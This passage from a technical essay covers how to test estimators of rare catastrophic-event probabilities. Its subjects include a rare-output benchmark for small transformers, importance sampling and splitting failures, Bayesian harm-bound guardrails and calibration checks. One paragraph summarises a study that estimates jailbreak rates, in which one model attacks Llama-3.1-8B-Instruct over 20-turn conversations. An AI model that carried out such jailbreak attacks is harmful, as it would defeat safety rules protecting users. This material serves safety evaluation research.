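Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal with real estimators. They compared their own method, GA-AMLS, which approaches the rare event in stages, with Wu and Hilton's QLD, which extrapolates from a language model's internal activations. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lower average loss on the smallest of three language models (17 against 67) and on the largest (28 against 47), and the two methods were nearly equal on the middle one. At α = 2, QLD had the lower average loss on all three, with 7.9 against 670 on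 the smallest. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, but overestimates add little to the loss at α = 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the true probability on average but sometimes falls far below it, and a few such underestimates can make its average loss very large.

This effect is known in finance, where researchers use the Itakura–Saito formula, under the name QLIKE, to score forecasts of how much prices will vary. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) criticises QLIKE for wrongly favouring forecasts that are biased upwards. Whether that is wrong depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, a loss that treats them alike will favour the wrong method.

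A tendency to report high numbers can be correct. Suppose an estimator's uncertainty about the exponent follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The mean of the possible probabilities is then about 14 times the median, so the estimator gets its best expected proper score by reporting 14 times its median guess. QLD's bias comes from treating parts of the activations as independent when they may not be, rather than from a deliberate hedge of this kind, and nothing ensures that the bias will have the right size, or even the right sign, on another problem.

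Wu and Hilton had also scored their methods by squared log error and seen no reversal. They called the results "qualitatively identical", and the average losses do put all five methods in the same order for each language model. Their fitted curve helps to explain this. They fitted a separate curve for each loss before scoring. If a method's estimates are always ten times too high, the fit can remove that bias by setting a to one tenth.

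The fit may also have changed the ranking of the methods. In Wu and Hilton's results, two methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare output both beat QLD on average. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, which included many zeros from the search methods, and QLD did much better than both. On the smallest model at α = 1.5, QLD's loss was 67, compared with 225 and 456 for the search methods. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in QLD's published code, and the fix improved its estimates, so the zeros may not fully explain the difference.

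### What the average leaves out

The average squared log error equals the square of the bias (the average log error) plus the scatter (the variance of the log errors). An estimator that is ten times too high in every world scores 1, and so does one that is ten times too high in half of the worlds and ten times too low in the rest. Dividing by ten would correct the first estimator, provided that its bias is the same outside the test, but rescaling by a constant would not improve the second.

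Rerunning an estimator on the same target doesn't reveal how much its error varies between targets. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 target outputs. Repeated estimates for the same target typically had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 powers of ten, while errors across targets had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the setting. A user might trust five closely matching estimates even though all five could be a thousand times too low.

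Even an unbiased estimator can be too low in nearly every run. Suppose an estimator returns half the true probability in 999 runs out of 1,000 and about 500 times the true probability in the other. It is correct on average, but there is a 90% chance that a hundred runs will all return the low value. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* warns that a sampler behaves this way when it misses an important region of the rare event, and that the user sees no sign of the problem. In a synthetic environment, the tester would notice the error because the true probability is known.

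Specialists disagree about how harshly to judge such an estimator. The traditional criterion is relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability, which is very large here because of the occasional huge value. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this criterion can be too strict. It proposes measuring how likely the estimate is to miss the true probability by more than a chosen fraction, given a realistic number of samples. The paper offers this as a complement to relative error because the new criterion carries a risk of underestimation. The percentile used by Yang and colleagues is similar. It would give the imaginary estimator a score of 0.3, which is fair for someone who can tolerate an error of a factor of two. But the percentile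 does not show how bad the worst 5% of runs are, so a tester who cares about those has to report them separately.

Averages over worlds can also mislead. GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tied on average across eight input distributions for the middle language model, but GA-AMLS was usually much better and once much worse. On the distribution of hexadecimal characters, GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had a loss of 66. On the other seven, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD averaged 52. Someone who must rely on an estimate in an unfamiliar world therefore has reason to look at the worst case before the average.

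The results also depend on how rare the events are. Parulekar and Liu grouped the targets for the middle model by rarity. For the rarest, with probabilities between about 1 and 5 in a billion, GA-AMLS had a loss of 18 and QLD had a loss of 108. For the most common, with probabilities above about 5 in ten million, GA-AMLS had a loss of 89 and QLD had a loss of 15. Which method wins overall therefore depends on the mix of rarities the tester chooses. Reporting the loss for each band avoids this problem.

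### Intervals that should contain the truth

Some estimators give an interval as well as a single number. A 95% interval is valid if it contains the true probability at least 95% of the time. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, add that a useful interval must be narrow relative to the probability, since the interval from 0 to 1 is always valid but uninformative. They studied intervals computed from a simple count of hits. The textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, can contain the true probability much less often than it should. The exact interval, based on the binomial distribution, is always valid but somewhat too wide.

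The textbook and exact intervals differ greatly when hits are few. With enough trials to expect one hit, there is a 37% chance of no hits, in which case the textbook interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true probability. Overall, the textbook interval contains the true probability only 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the exact interval. With a tenth as many trials, the textbook figure drops to about 10%. Restricting the textbook interval to cases where hits seem numerous enough isn't safe either. Bai and Lam note that judging the expected number of hits from the observed number relies on the same approximation that is in doubt.

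With many test worlds, a tester can check a method's intervals by counting how many contain the truth. Counting works here, as it does for rain forecasts, because a 95% interval should miss the truth in one world out of twenty, however rare the catastrophe is. A hundred worlds are enough to expose serious overconfidence, although the share of a sound method's intervals that contain the truth will still vary by about two percentage points either way. Twenty worlds are too few, because a method whose 95% intervals contain the truth only 85% of the time would still get at least 19 of them right in about one test out of six.

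Coverage should also be reported separately by how rare the event is. If 95% intervals contain the true probability in only half of the worlds with the rarest events but in all the others, and one world in ten has such an event, overall coverage is exactly 95% and the failures don't show.

A method that derives its interval from the spread of its own repeated runs will usually fail this check, because that spread reflects the noise in the calculation but not bias or the scatter in errors between targets. If GA-AMLS derived its interval this way, its 95% interval would extend about 0.2 powers of ten on either side of the estimate. Even with no bias and the smallest scatter between targets that Parulekar and Liu measured, such intervals would contain the true value only about a fifth of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

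### When the reference is noisy

All these scores take the truth as known, but a reference probability from a few hits can be wrong by half. Some losses cope with this better than others. Write r for the reference. The difference between the Itakura–Saito losses of two estimates, q₁ and q₂, is

r·(1/q₁ − 1/q₂) + ln(q₁/q₂).

The difference between the losses is a linear function of r, so if r is right on average, the difference is too. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2021) proves this for every proper loss that rewards reporting the mean. The result does not hold for squared log error, because the logarithm of a noisy count is not right on average. It also fails for the Shifted-Power loss at α = 1.5 once that loss has been rescaled for averaging, because the scaling factor depends on the reference.

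A reference that is right on average is of little use if its noise hides the difference between forecasts. Holzmann and Klar simulated price data from a known model and compared its forecasts with those of three cruder models. When they used the squared daily price change as the reference, the correct model's lead could have been due to chance. With a more precise reference built from five-minute price changes, its lead over all three was statistically significant. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) shows that a large enough error in the reference will reverse the ranking in a single comparison.

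Parulekar and Liu address noisy references by discarding targets whose references are based on too few hits. Requiring at least 20 hits keeps the relative error of the reference below about 22%, and requiring 50 keeps it below about 14%. With these filters, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, most clearly on the middle model. This was mainly because filtering removed the rarest targets, where GA-AMLS does best, rather than because of noise in the references. Among targets with 50 to 199 hits, which are still rare but have fairly reliable references, GA-AMLS beat QLD on all three models. It also stayed ahead after filtering when the rarest remaining targets received extra weight.

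On the smallest model, the 50-hit rule removes 712 of 2,048 targets, including nearly all those rarer than about one in a hundred million, which were meant to be the hardest part of the test. Like any cut-off on noisy counts, the rule also keeps some targets whose counts were high by chance, so their reference probabilities are too high unless the tester measures them again with new samples.

Yang and colleagues avoided most of this by choosing events with a more precise reference. One such event is the appearance of a particular word in a text generated by a language model. For each text, they added up the probabilities that the model gave the word at each step until its first appearance, rather than scoring the text 1 or 0 according to whether the word appeared. The average of these sums equals the probability of the event, and every text contributes to it, even if the word never appears.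 The reference had a relative error of 0.74% for the rarest events they report on the smaller of their two models, with texts of 50 tokens.

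## Tests of the calculation when the model is given

When a tester gives the estimator the complete model, as Wu and Hilton did with their language models, a wrong answer can come only from the calculation. The estimator can run the model as often as its budget allows, and in many tests it can also use the model's internal workings. The budget is too small for plain sampling to find the event, so the estimator needs another method.

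### Two ways to reach a rare event

Most of the methods under test build on one of two ideas. Importance sampling runs the model under altered probabilities that make the catastrophe common. It corrects for the change by giving each run a weight, which is the run's probability under the original probabilities divided by its probability under the altered, or *tilted*, ones. The earlier random walk to level 20 rises with probability 1/3 and falls with probability 2/3. If the estimator swaps the two probabilities, about half of the runs reach level 20. Each rise is now twice as likely as before and each fall half as likely. A run from 1 to 20 has nineteen more rises than falls, so every catastrophic run has a weight of (1/2)¹⁹. Since about half of the runs are catastrophic, the estimate is about half of that weight, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is the right answer. A hundred runs get within about 10%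 of it, while plain counting takes about a hundred million.

Splitting keeps the original rules and breaks the climb into likelier stages. From level 1, the walk reaches level 5 before 0 with probability 1/31. The probability of then getting from 5 to 10 is 1/33, and the probabilities of getting from 10 to 15 and from 15 to 20 are each about 1/32. The product of these four probabilities is the probability of the catastrophe. The estimator starts 10,000 runs at level 1, counts how many reach level 5, starts another 10,000 from there, and repeats this for the remaining stages. These 40,000 short runs give the probability of the catastrophe to within about 11%. In a more complicated world, the estimator copies the runs that have come closest to the catastrophe and continues from the copies, so it needs a score for how close each run is.

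### The 2024 benchmark

Wu and Hilton built their benchmark at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. The benchmark uses three small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary. Tokens that fit better as the next one get higher logits. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input.

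The inputs come from eight distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, two produce scrambled English and Spanish, and another produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation. Each input is 21 to 34 tokens long, and the random tokens are independent of one another. The rare event is that the model outputs a particular target token. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal inputs had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. There were 5,926 targets across all models and distributions. Each method could make about 2¹⁶ model calls.

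Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples tokens that tend to raise the target's logit with higher probability at each position in the input. It identifies these tokens from gradients, which measure how the logit responds to small changes in the input, and refines the probabilities over 256 batches of 256 inputs. It treats each position separately, so it can't favour two tokens that raise the logit only in combination. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs where the target has a high logit.

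The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary runs and don't search for inputs that trigger the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's last internal activations, a list of 512 numbers, for 65,536 random inputs. It splits each list into a part along one direction that favours the target and a part containing the rest. Combining every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and QLD's estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and the method reduces the number of samples needed only if both parts influence the result. In Wu and Hilton's idealised example, an event with probability one in a billion takes about 32,000 samples if the parts matter equally, 100,000 if one has twice the influence of the other, and a billion if only one matters. Gaussian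 Logit Difference (GLD), the last method, is a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then estimates how often the gap reaches zero.

The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared log errors into typical error factors, so 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low. Wu and Hilton calculated these errors after fitting the estimates to known probabilities, a step that Parulekar and Liu later rejected.

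| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Best single number for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD, and GLD was barely better than giving the same number for every target. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. The results on one input distribution fit this explanation well. Its prompts assign a word to each of several letters, as in "A for American R for Return", and end with a letter whose word the model must supply. The natural answer depends on both that letter and an earlier word. With these prompts on the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of 2.7 and ITGIS by 8.5. With the Spanish inputs, however, ITGIS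 was typically off by a factor of 6.4 and MHIS by 9.0.

Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and fixed them before trying the other four, so that they couldn't tailor the methods to the whole test. The results were much the same on both halves, and on the four-layer model MHIS, ITGIS and QLD all had slightly lower average losses on the unseen half. Wu and Hilton did tune the strength of the tilt separately for all eight distributions, but only on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are large enough for a user to measure by plain sampling. All eight distributions draw their tokens independently, so a method that fails when tokens depend on each other, as they do in real text, could still do well on both halves.

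Running QLD with many more samples improved its estimates, but they levelled off while still worse than those of the importance samplers, which suggests that the assumption of independence was the main problem. Wu and Hilton nevertheless saw promise in methods like QLD because searching for a trigger is sometimes hopeless. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, for example, it is easy to work out that any particular 256-bit hash has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but nobody can find an input that produces it. In his 2025 talk, Hilton likewise argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than those that only observe its outputs.

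### Splitting inside the network

The importance samplers led QLD in the 2024 results but lost that lead in 2026, when Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. Their own method, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to the model's activations. Splitting moves toward the rare event gradually, which is easier with activations because they can change by tiny amounts, whereas changing a word in a text is always a jump.

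GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below that round's cutoff. It repeats this until the target's logit is the highest. An event with probability one in a hundred million takes about 20 rounds.

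The random steps have to follow the distribution of activations that the inputs produce, which has no formula. Parulekar and Liu therefore fitted a distribution to 65,536 recorded activations, after rescaling them to remove correlations. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution and treats the 512 coordinates as independent. GA-AMLS estimates the target's probability under this fitted distribution, so any mismatch with the real activations biases the result. This bias is a computation error because the language model and its inputs are given, but, as with a model error, more sampling doesn't remove it. GA-AMLS may also reach activations that no text can produce.

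The estimates were worst for the hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu took 12 targets for these inputs on the two-layer model and varied the tails of the fitted distribution. With normal tails, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With the heavier tails they usually use, only one estimate was that low, and with still heavier tails, none were. Letting many coordinates be extreme at the same time also fixed the one bad estimate. This is limited evidence, with only 12 targets and one run for each, but it suggests that the fitted distribution caused the errors.

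The sampler's own diagnostics indicated that it was exploring the fitted distribution well. It accepted about 57% of its proposed steps, close to the theoretical ideal, even in runs that ended far too low. In a sample of runs, the scores became nearly uncorrelated with earlier values within about 9 to 13 of the 900 steps.

GA-AMLS also takes much more compute. On the two-layer model, it took 408 seconds per target, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. The benchmark's limit on model calls doesn't account for this difference, because GA-AMLS only has to rerun the last step of the model to score an activation. It does this about 36 million times for one target when using 2,000 activations, 900 steps and 20 rounds. Its lower error under some losses was therefore not achieved with equal compute.

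In the tests above, the input is random and determines the output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead fixes the question and estimates how often the model's random answers are harmful. It also uses importance sampling. It alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights them by how likely the original model was to give them.

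### Learned scores and uncertain references

In the language-model benchmark, the logits provide a natural score for splitting, but many other problems have no obvious measure of how close an input is to failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from examples. It locates known failures in a neural network's internal representation and scores new inputs by their position relative to those failures.

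The first test of SCARCE used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It measured how often a classifier changed its answer when an image was altered at random. The reference probability for each image came from a million alterations. Over 100 images that hadn't been used to select the scores, the average reference probability was 4.03 in 1,000. SCARCE's five best scores gave averages between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000, while a conventional splitting method gave 9.6 in 1,000. The conventional method's average error per image was about 400 to 500 times as large. But a probability of four in a thousand isn't very small, and plain sampling would measure it to within 10% in about 25,000 runs. The learned score beat the conventional one in this test, but the result gives little evidence of how it would do with rare events.

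The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. One model attacked another, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in 20-turn conversations, and a third model judged whether the replies were unsafe. The attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time. To turn this into a rare event, Wang and colleagues assumed that only a small fraction of users attack, as few as one in 1,000 in the main results. They multiplied the success rate by that fraction, assuming that the other users contribute almost nothing to the overall rate.

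The best of their scores matched the reference probabilities to within 2.6% on average. The references, however, were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as agreement within that uncertainty. The agreement is closer than one would expect. If the 28% refers to 95% intervals, even a perfect estimator would differ from such references by about 11% on average, so the estimates and references probably share some of the same noise. One way this could happen is through a correction that SCARCE applies. It estimates how often the score is high, then converts the result using labelled conversations:

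P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × P(jailbreak | high score) / P(high score | jailbreak)

This is Bayes' rule. If the labelled conversations are the same ones that supplied the reference, the formula will reproduce the reference almost automatically, including its sampling error.

The correction also has to suit the kind of attack. On a second style of jailbreak, the original correction gave an error of about 42%. A new correction reduced the error to 2.9%, but it required labelled examples of the new attacks.

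Wang and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption about the sampler, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability being estimated, with 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't limit how far the estimate can be too low, which is the more dangerous error when the event is a catastrophe.

### Calculating without samples

For some networks, one can estimate the probability without running any inputs through them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. (The Wu of the 2024 benchmark is Gabriel Wu.) Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each number in the result. The weights are random, so a generator can produce any number of test networks. The estimator receives the weights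 of one network and has to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

The method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network using statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The method calculates exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants, then uses a polynomial approximation for the function that follows. This gives an approximate description of the output's distribution, including its tails.

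Such a calculation takes little more computation when the event is rarer. For an exactly normal output, the chance of exceeding the average by six standard deviations, about one in a billion, is as easy to calculate as the chance of exceeding it by three, about one in 740. But small departures from normality matter much more in the far tail. To first order, a fourth-order cumulant of 0.1 in an output with variance 1 raises the probability at three standard deviations by about a quarter and multiplies the probability at six by about six. An estimator that tracked only averages and variances would miss these increases.

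Wu and colleagues prove that the fastest version of their method takes about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions when the required accuracy is high enough. They also tested the method on networks with four hidden layers, a width of 256 and a standard non-polynomial function. It beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. When they used it to estimate tail probabilities, its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

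These networks are an unusually favourable case because the approximation relies on the numbers in a layer being only weakly correlated, as they are with random weights. Training can create much stronger structure. In the trained transformers of the language-model benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found a few activation coordinates that varied far more than the rest. It is an open question whether calculation can also beat sampling in those transformers.

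### A small error bar around a wrong answer

An importance sampler can settle on a wrong answer with a small error bar, which is harder to notice than an estimate of zero. A standard recipe for choosing the tilt comes from large deviations theory, which studies how rare events are most likely to come about. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples in which this recipe provably performs badly, and it can do much worse than plain sampling. This can happen when the event can occur by two routes and the tilt favours one while making the other even less likely. Almost no run then takes the second route, and any run that does has an enormous weight.

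Imagine a plant with six valves. Each valve, independently, jams open with probability 0.05, jams shut with probability 0.1, and otherwise works. The plant explodes if all six jam open or all six jam shut. The true probability of an explosion is

0.05⁶ + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0000010156,

or just over one in a million, and the shut route accounts for more than 98% of it. An engineer who has thought only of the open route tilts the simulation so that each valve jams open with probability 0.9 and shut with probability 0.01.

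| Route | True probability | Probability per tilted run | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six open | 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.53 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All six shut | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁶ |

In each row, the last two numbers multiply to give the true probability, so the method is correct on average. In 10,000 tilted runs, however, the engineer will see about 5,300 explosions, all by the open route. The estimate will be about 1.56 × 10⁻⁸, with a standard error of 0.9%, but the true probability is 65 times higher. Repeating the simulation with new random numbers will give nearly the same answer, and ten times as many runs will only reduce the standard error. The chance that 10,000 runs include even one explosion by the shut route is one in a hundred million. If one did occur, its weight would raise the estimate to 100, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

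The error bar is wrong because the engineer computes it from the spread of the observed weights, which never include the weight responsible for nearly all the true variance. Estimating the probability to within 10% would take about 10¹⁴ tilted runs, a million times as many as with plain sampling. Plain sampling with 10,000 runs would also be of little use, since it would produce no explosions 99% of the time. But the rule of three would then give a correct, though loose, upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the probability.

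In a test world, the tester can detect the failure by comparing the estimate with the known probability, and can compute the probability of each route separately to see which one the estimator missed.

In *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, Chan and Lai (2007) address the problem by sampling from a mixture of tilted distributions. For the plant, the engineer could tilt half of the runs towards open valves and half towards shut ones. Ten thousand runs would then give the true probability to within about 1.6%. But the engineer has to know or be able to find out that there is a shut route. When the routes are unknown, mixing in untilted runs is safer. If half of the runs follow the original rules, no weight can exceed 2, so the method never needs much more than twice as many runs as plain sampling. But 10,000 runs would still almost certainly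 miss the shut route, and the estimate would be about 1.56 × 10⁻⁸.

Splitting can fail in the same way. If the score counts valves that have jammed open, each round discards the runs that were heading for failure through valves jamming shut.

### The inputs and the model

Even a perfect calculation applies only to the model and inputs that the tester supplied, and users will send different inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in deployment. If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as in the test, the probability of the rare event in deployment is at most K times its probability in the test. But K grows very quickly with the length of the input. If an input has 30 independent tokens and each can be twice as likely in deployment, K is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so a test probability of one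 in a billion would not rule out any probability in deployment.

The benchmark's rare event is also much simpler than a real failure. A developer worried about a single output token could block it. The failures that matter are more likely to involve long texts or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester could define some of these precisely, for instance by using another language model to check whether a piece of code contains a bug. The estimator would then calculate how often the second model classifies the code as buggy, which may differ from how often the code has a bug.

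When the model is learned from data, like the boiler model that omits the frost, even a correct calculation will reproduce the model's errors.

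## Tests of Bayesian learners that weigh many possible worlds

A learner can guard against a wrong world model by keeping many models and weighing them against the data. A Bayesian learner starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of possible worlds it can represent, and assigns each world a prior probability. After every observation, it multiplies each world's probability by the probability of that observation in that world, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The updated probabilities are its posterior.

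A learner might consider two possible worlds for the boiler. One has frost and a daily burst probability of 25 in a million. The other has independent faults and a daily burst probability of one in a million. The learner initially gives each world a 50% probability, then reads a 10,000-day log with ten faults of each kind and no burst. This log is about 0.78 times as likely in the frost world as in the other, so the probability of the frost world falls only to 44%.

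The learner can average the two burst probabilities, weighted by this posterior, which gives about 12 in a million. Or it can cautiously take the highest burst probability among the worlds that are still plausible, which gives 25 in a million. Both estimates are much closer to the truth than the estimate from a model without frost, but they depend far more on the prior than on the log. If the learner had given the frost world a prior probability of one in a thousand, its average would be 1.02 in a million.

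### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied the cautious approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They call each candidate world a theory and look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, which the learner doesn't know. The highest probability of harm under any theory would be a valid but useless bound, since some far-fetched theory nearly always predicts disaster. They therefore take the maximum over a smaller set of theories. They rank the theories from most to least probable and include a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. At α = 1 the set contains only the top theory, and it grows as α shrinks.

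They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the candidate set,

at every step and for every action.

The proof limits how far the data can mislead the learner. When the data come from the true theory, the expected value of 1 divided by that theory's posterior never rises from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity has at most a probability δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. For example, a gambler at a fair table has at most one chance in twenty of ever multiplying a stake by twenty. Applied to the posterior, the inequality means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. It then stays above α, so the true theory stays in the candidate set and the maximum over that set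 is at least the true value.

The true theory must therefore have a nonzero prior probability. If its prior is zero, its posterior stays at zero whatever the data, and no positive α meets the condition. The user also needs some idea of how small the prior might be. For example, with 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.00005.

For rare events, the bound can take a very long time to fall. In the two-world boiler example, δ = 5% requires α to be just under 2.5%. If the boiler has no frost problem, the bound stays at 25 in a million until the posterior of the frost world drops below 2.5%, which takes about 145,000 burst-free days (400 years). The bound then drops to one in a million. By the rule of three, counting burst-free days would take three million days to give the same bound. The learner is twenty times faster only because its hypothesis class has no other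 worlds, such as one with a burst probability of five in a million.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a bandit, a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. At the start of each episode, the program gives each of ten arms a random list of ten bits, which the agent can see, and draws another list of ten bits, which is hidden. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its list and the hidden list have a 1. Each time the agent chooses an arm, it receives that average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

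There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent has one theory for each. It starts by giving the theories equal probabilities and updates these after each pull. It favours arms with high expected rewards but sometimes tries others. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, but ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold and the bandit explodes. The threshold is the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, about 4.1. The arms the agent favours are therefore also the most likely to make the bandit explode.

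Before each pull, a guardrail estimates the probability of an explosion for each arm and blocks any arm above a set limit. If it blocks all ten, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes, including one that uses the true theory, which the others lack.

| Guardrail | Estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true theory | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
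| Averaging | Posterior average over all theories | No explosions at low limits, many at higher ones; usually less reward than cheating |
| Cautious, α near 0 | Maximum over a large candidate set | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejects almost everything |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Maximum over a small candidate set | Many explosions, because it rarely rejects an arm |
| Independent-data version | Probability under the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | About as conservative as α near 0 |

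The last guardrail comes from a related theorem that assumes independent observations. This assumption fails in the bandit because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards. At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

The cheating guardrail's estimates were perfect, but it still allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1 per pull, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% risk per episode. Keeping the risk per episode to 1% would require a limit of about 0.0004 per pull.

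Bengio and colleagues also checked the bound directly. They had an agent pull arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail or early endings, and recorded how often the cautious estimate was higher than the true probability. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α. For larger values of α the actual frequency was well above this, but that is a weak test because the guarantee falls to zero once α reaches 1/1,024. At high α, the estimate was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. This serious failure was not visible in the overall frequency because the overestimates came from less dangerous arms.

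A Bayesian learner with little data normally underestimates the risk of dangerous arms somewhat. Most arms are much safer, so the prior pulls the estimate for a dangerous arm down towards that of a typical one until the learner has seen enough rewards to correct it. A low α counters this by keeping more of the theories that predict high risk in the candidate set.

The experiment is of little use for studying rare catastrophes, because an arm picked at random has about a 17% chance of exploding on each pull. It is also *well-specified*, meaning that the learner's hypothesis class includes the true world. The program even draws the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior. With only 1,024 theories, the agent can compute its posterior exactly, whereas Bengio and colleagues list efficient posterior estimation as an open problem for real systems. The agent also sees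 directly whether harm has occurred. In practice, a theory about actual harm and one about recorded harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails.

### Ranking the truth among the guesses

When a hypothesis class is too large to list, the learner has to approximate its posterior, usually by drawing samples from it. Talts and colleagues introduced a test for such approximations in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). It works as follows:

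1. Draw a world from the prior.
2. Draw data from that world.
3. Give the data to the learner, and have it draw, say, 99 worlds from its posterior.
4. Choose a quantity, such as the probability of the catastrophe, and count how many of the 99 worlds have a lower value than the true world. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank of the truth.
5. Repeat for many worlds and check that every rank is equally common.

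The test works because, given the data, the true world is a random draw from the exact posterior. If the learner's 99 worlds come from the same posterior, the truth is one of 100 interchangeable draws and is equally likely to have any rank. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) explains the method with an equivalent condition, that the posterior averaged over all possible data sets must equal the prior. Too many ranks near both 0 and 99 mean that the learner's posterior is too narrow, while too many near 99 alone mean that its estimates are too low.

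Because the true worlds are drawn from the learner's own prior, the test measures computation error but not model error. A uniform result also shows calibration only on average over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian inference is in general not calibrated for any single parameter value. A learner with an exact posterior can therefore pass the test and still tend to underestimate the risk in the most dangerous worlds.

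An approximate learner can pass despite a much larger error. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion in 999 worlds out of 1,000, and one in a thousand in the remaining world. The learner's data are 100 runs, which nearly always contain no catastrophe. The exact posterior average is then about 900 in a billion, almost all of it from the small chance of being in the dangerous world. A faulty sampler that never samples the dangerous world gives an estimate of one in a billion, which is about 900 times too low.

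Suppose a tester checks this sampler on 1,000 worlds and sorts the ranks into 20 bins, breaking ties at random. Each bin should hold about 50 worlds, with a standard deviation of about seven. The fault adds only about one world to the top bin, because about one of the 1,000 worlds is dangerous. The tester would need nearly half a million worlds for this excess to reach three standard deviations. Comparing the sampler's estimate with the exact posterior average, which is easy to compute here, would expose the fault on the first log.

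A learner that ignores its data and always samples from the prior also gets uniform ranks, because the true worlds come from the prior too. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity to rank affects which faults the test can detect. A quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood of the data under each world, would expose this learner.

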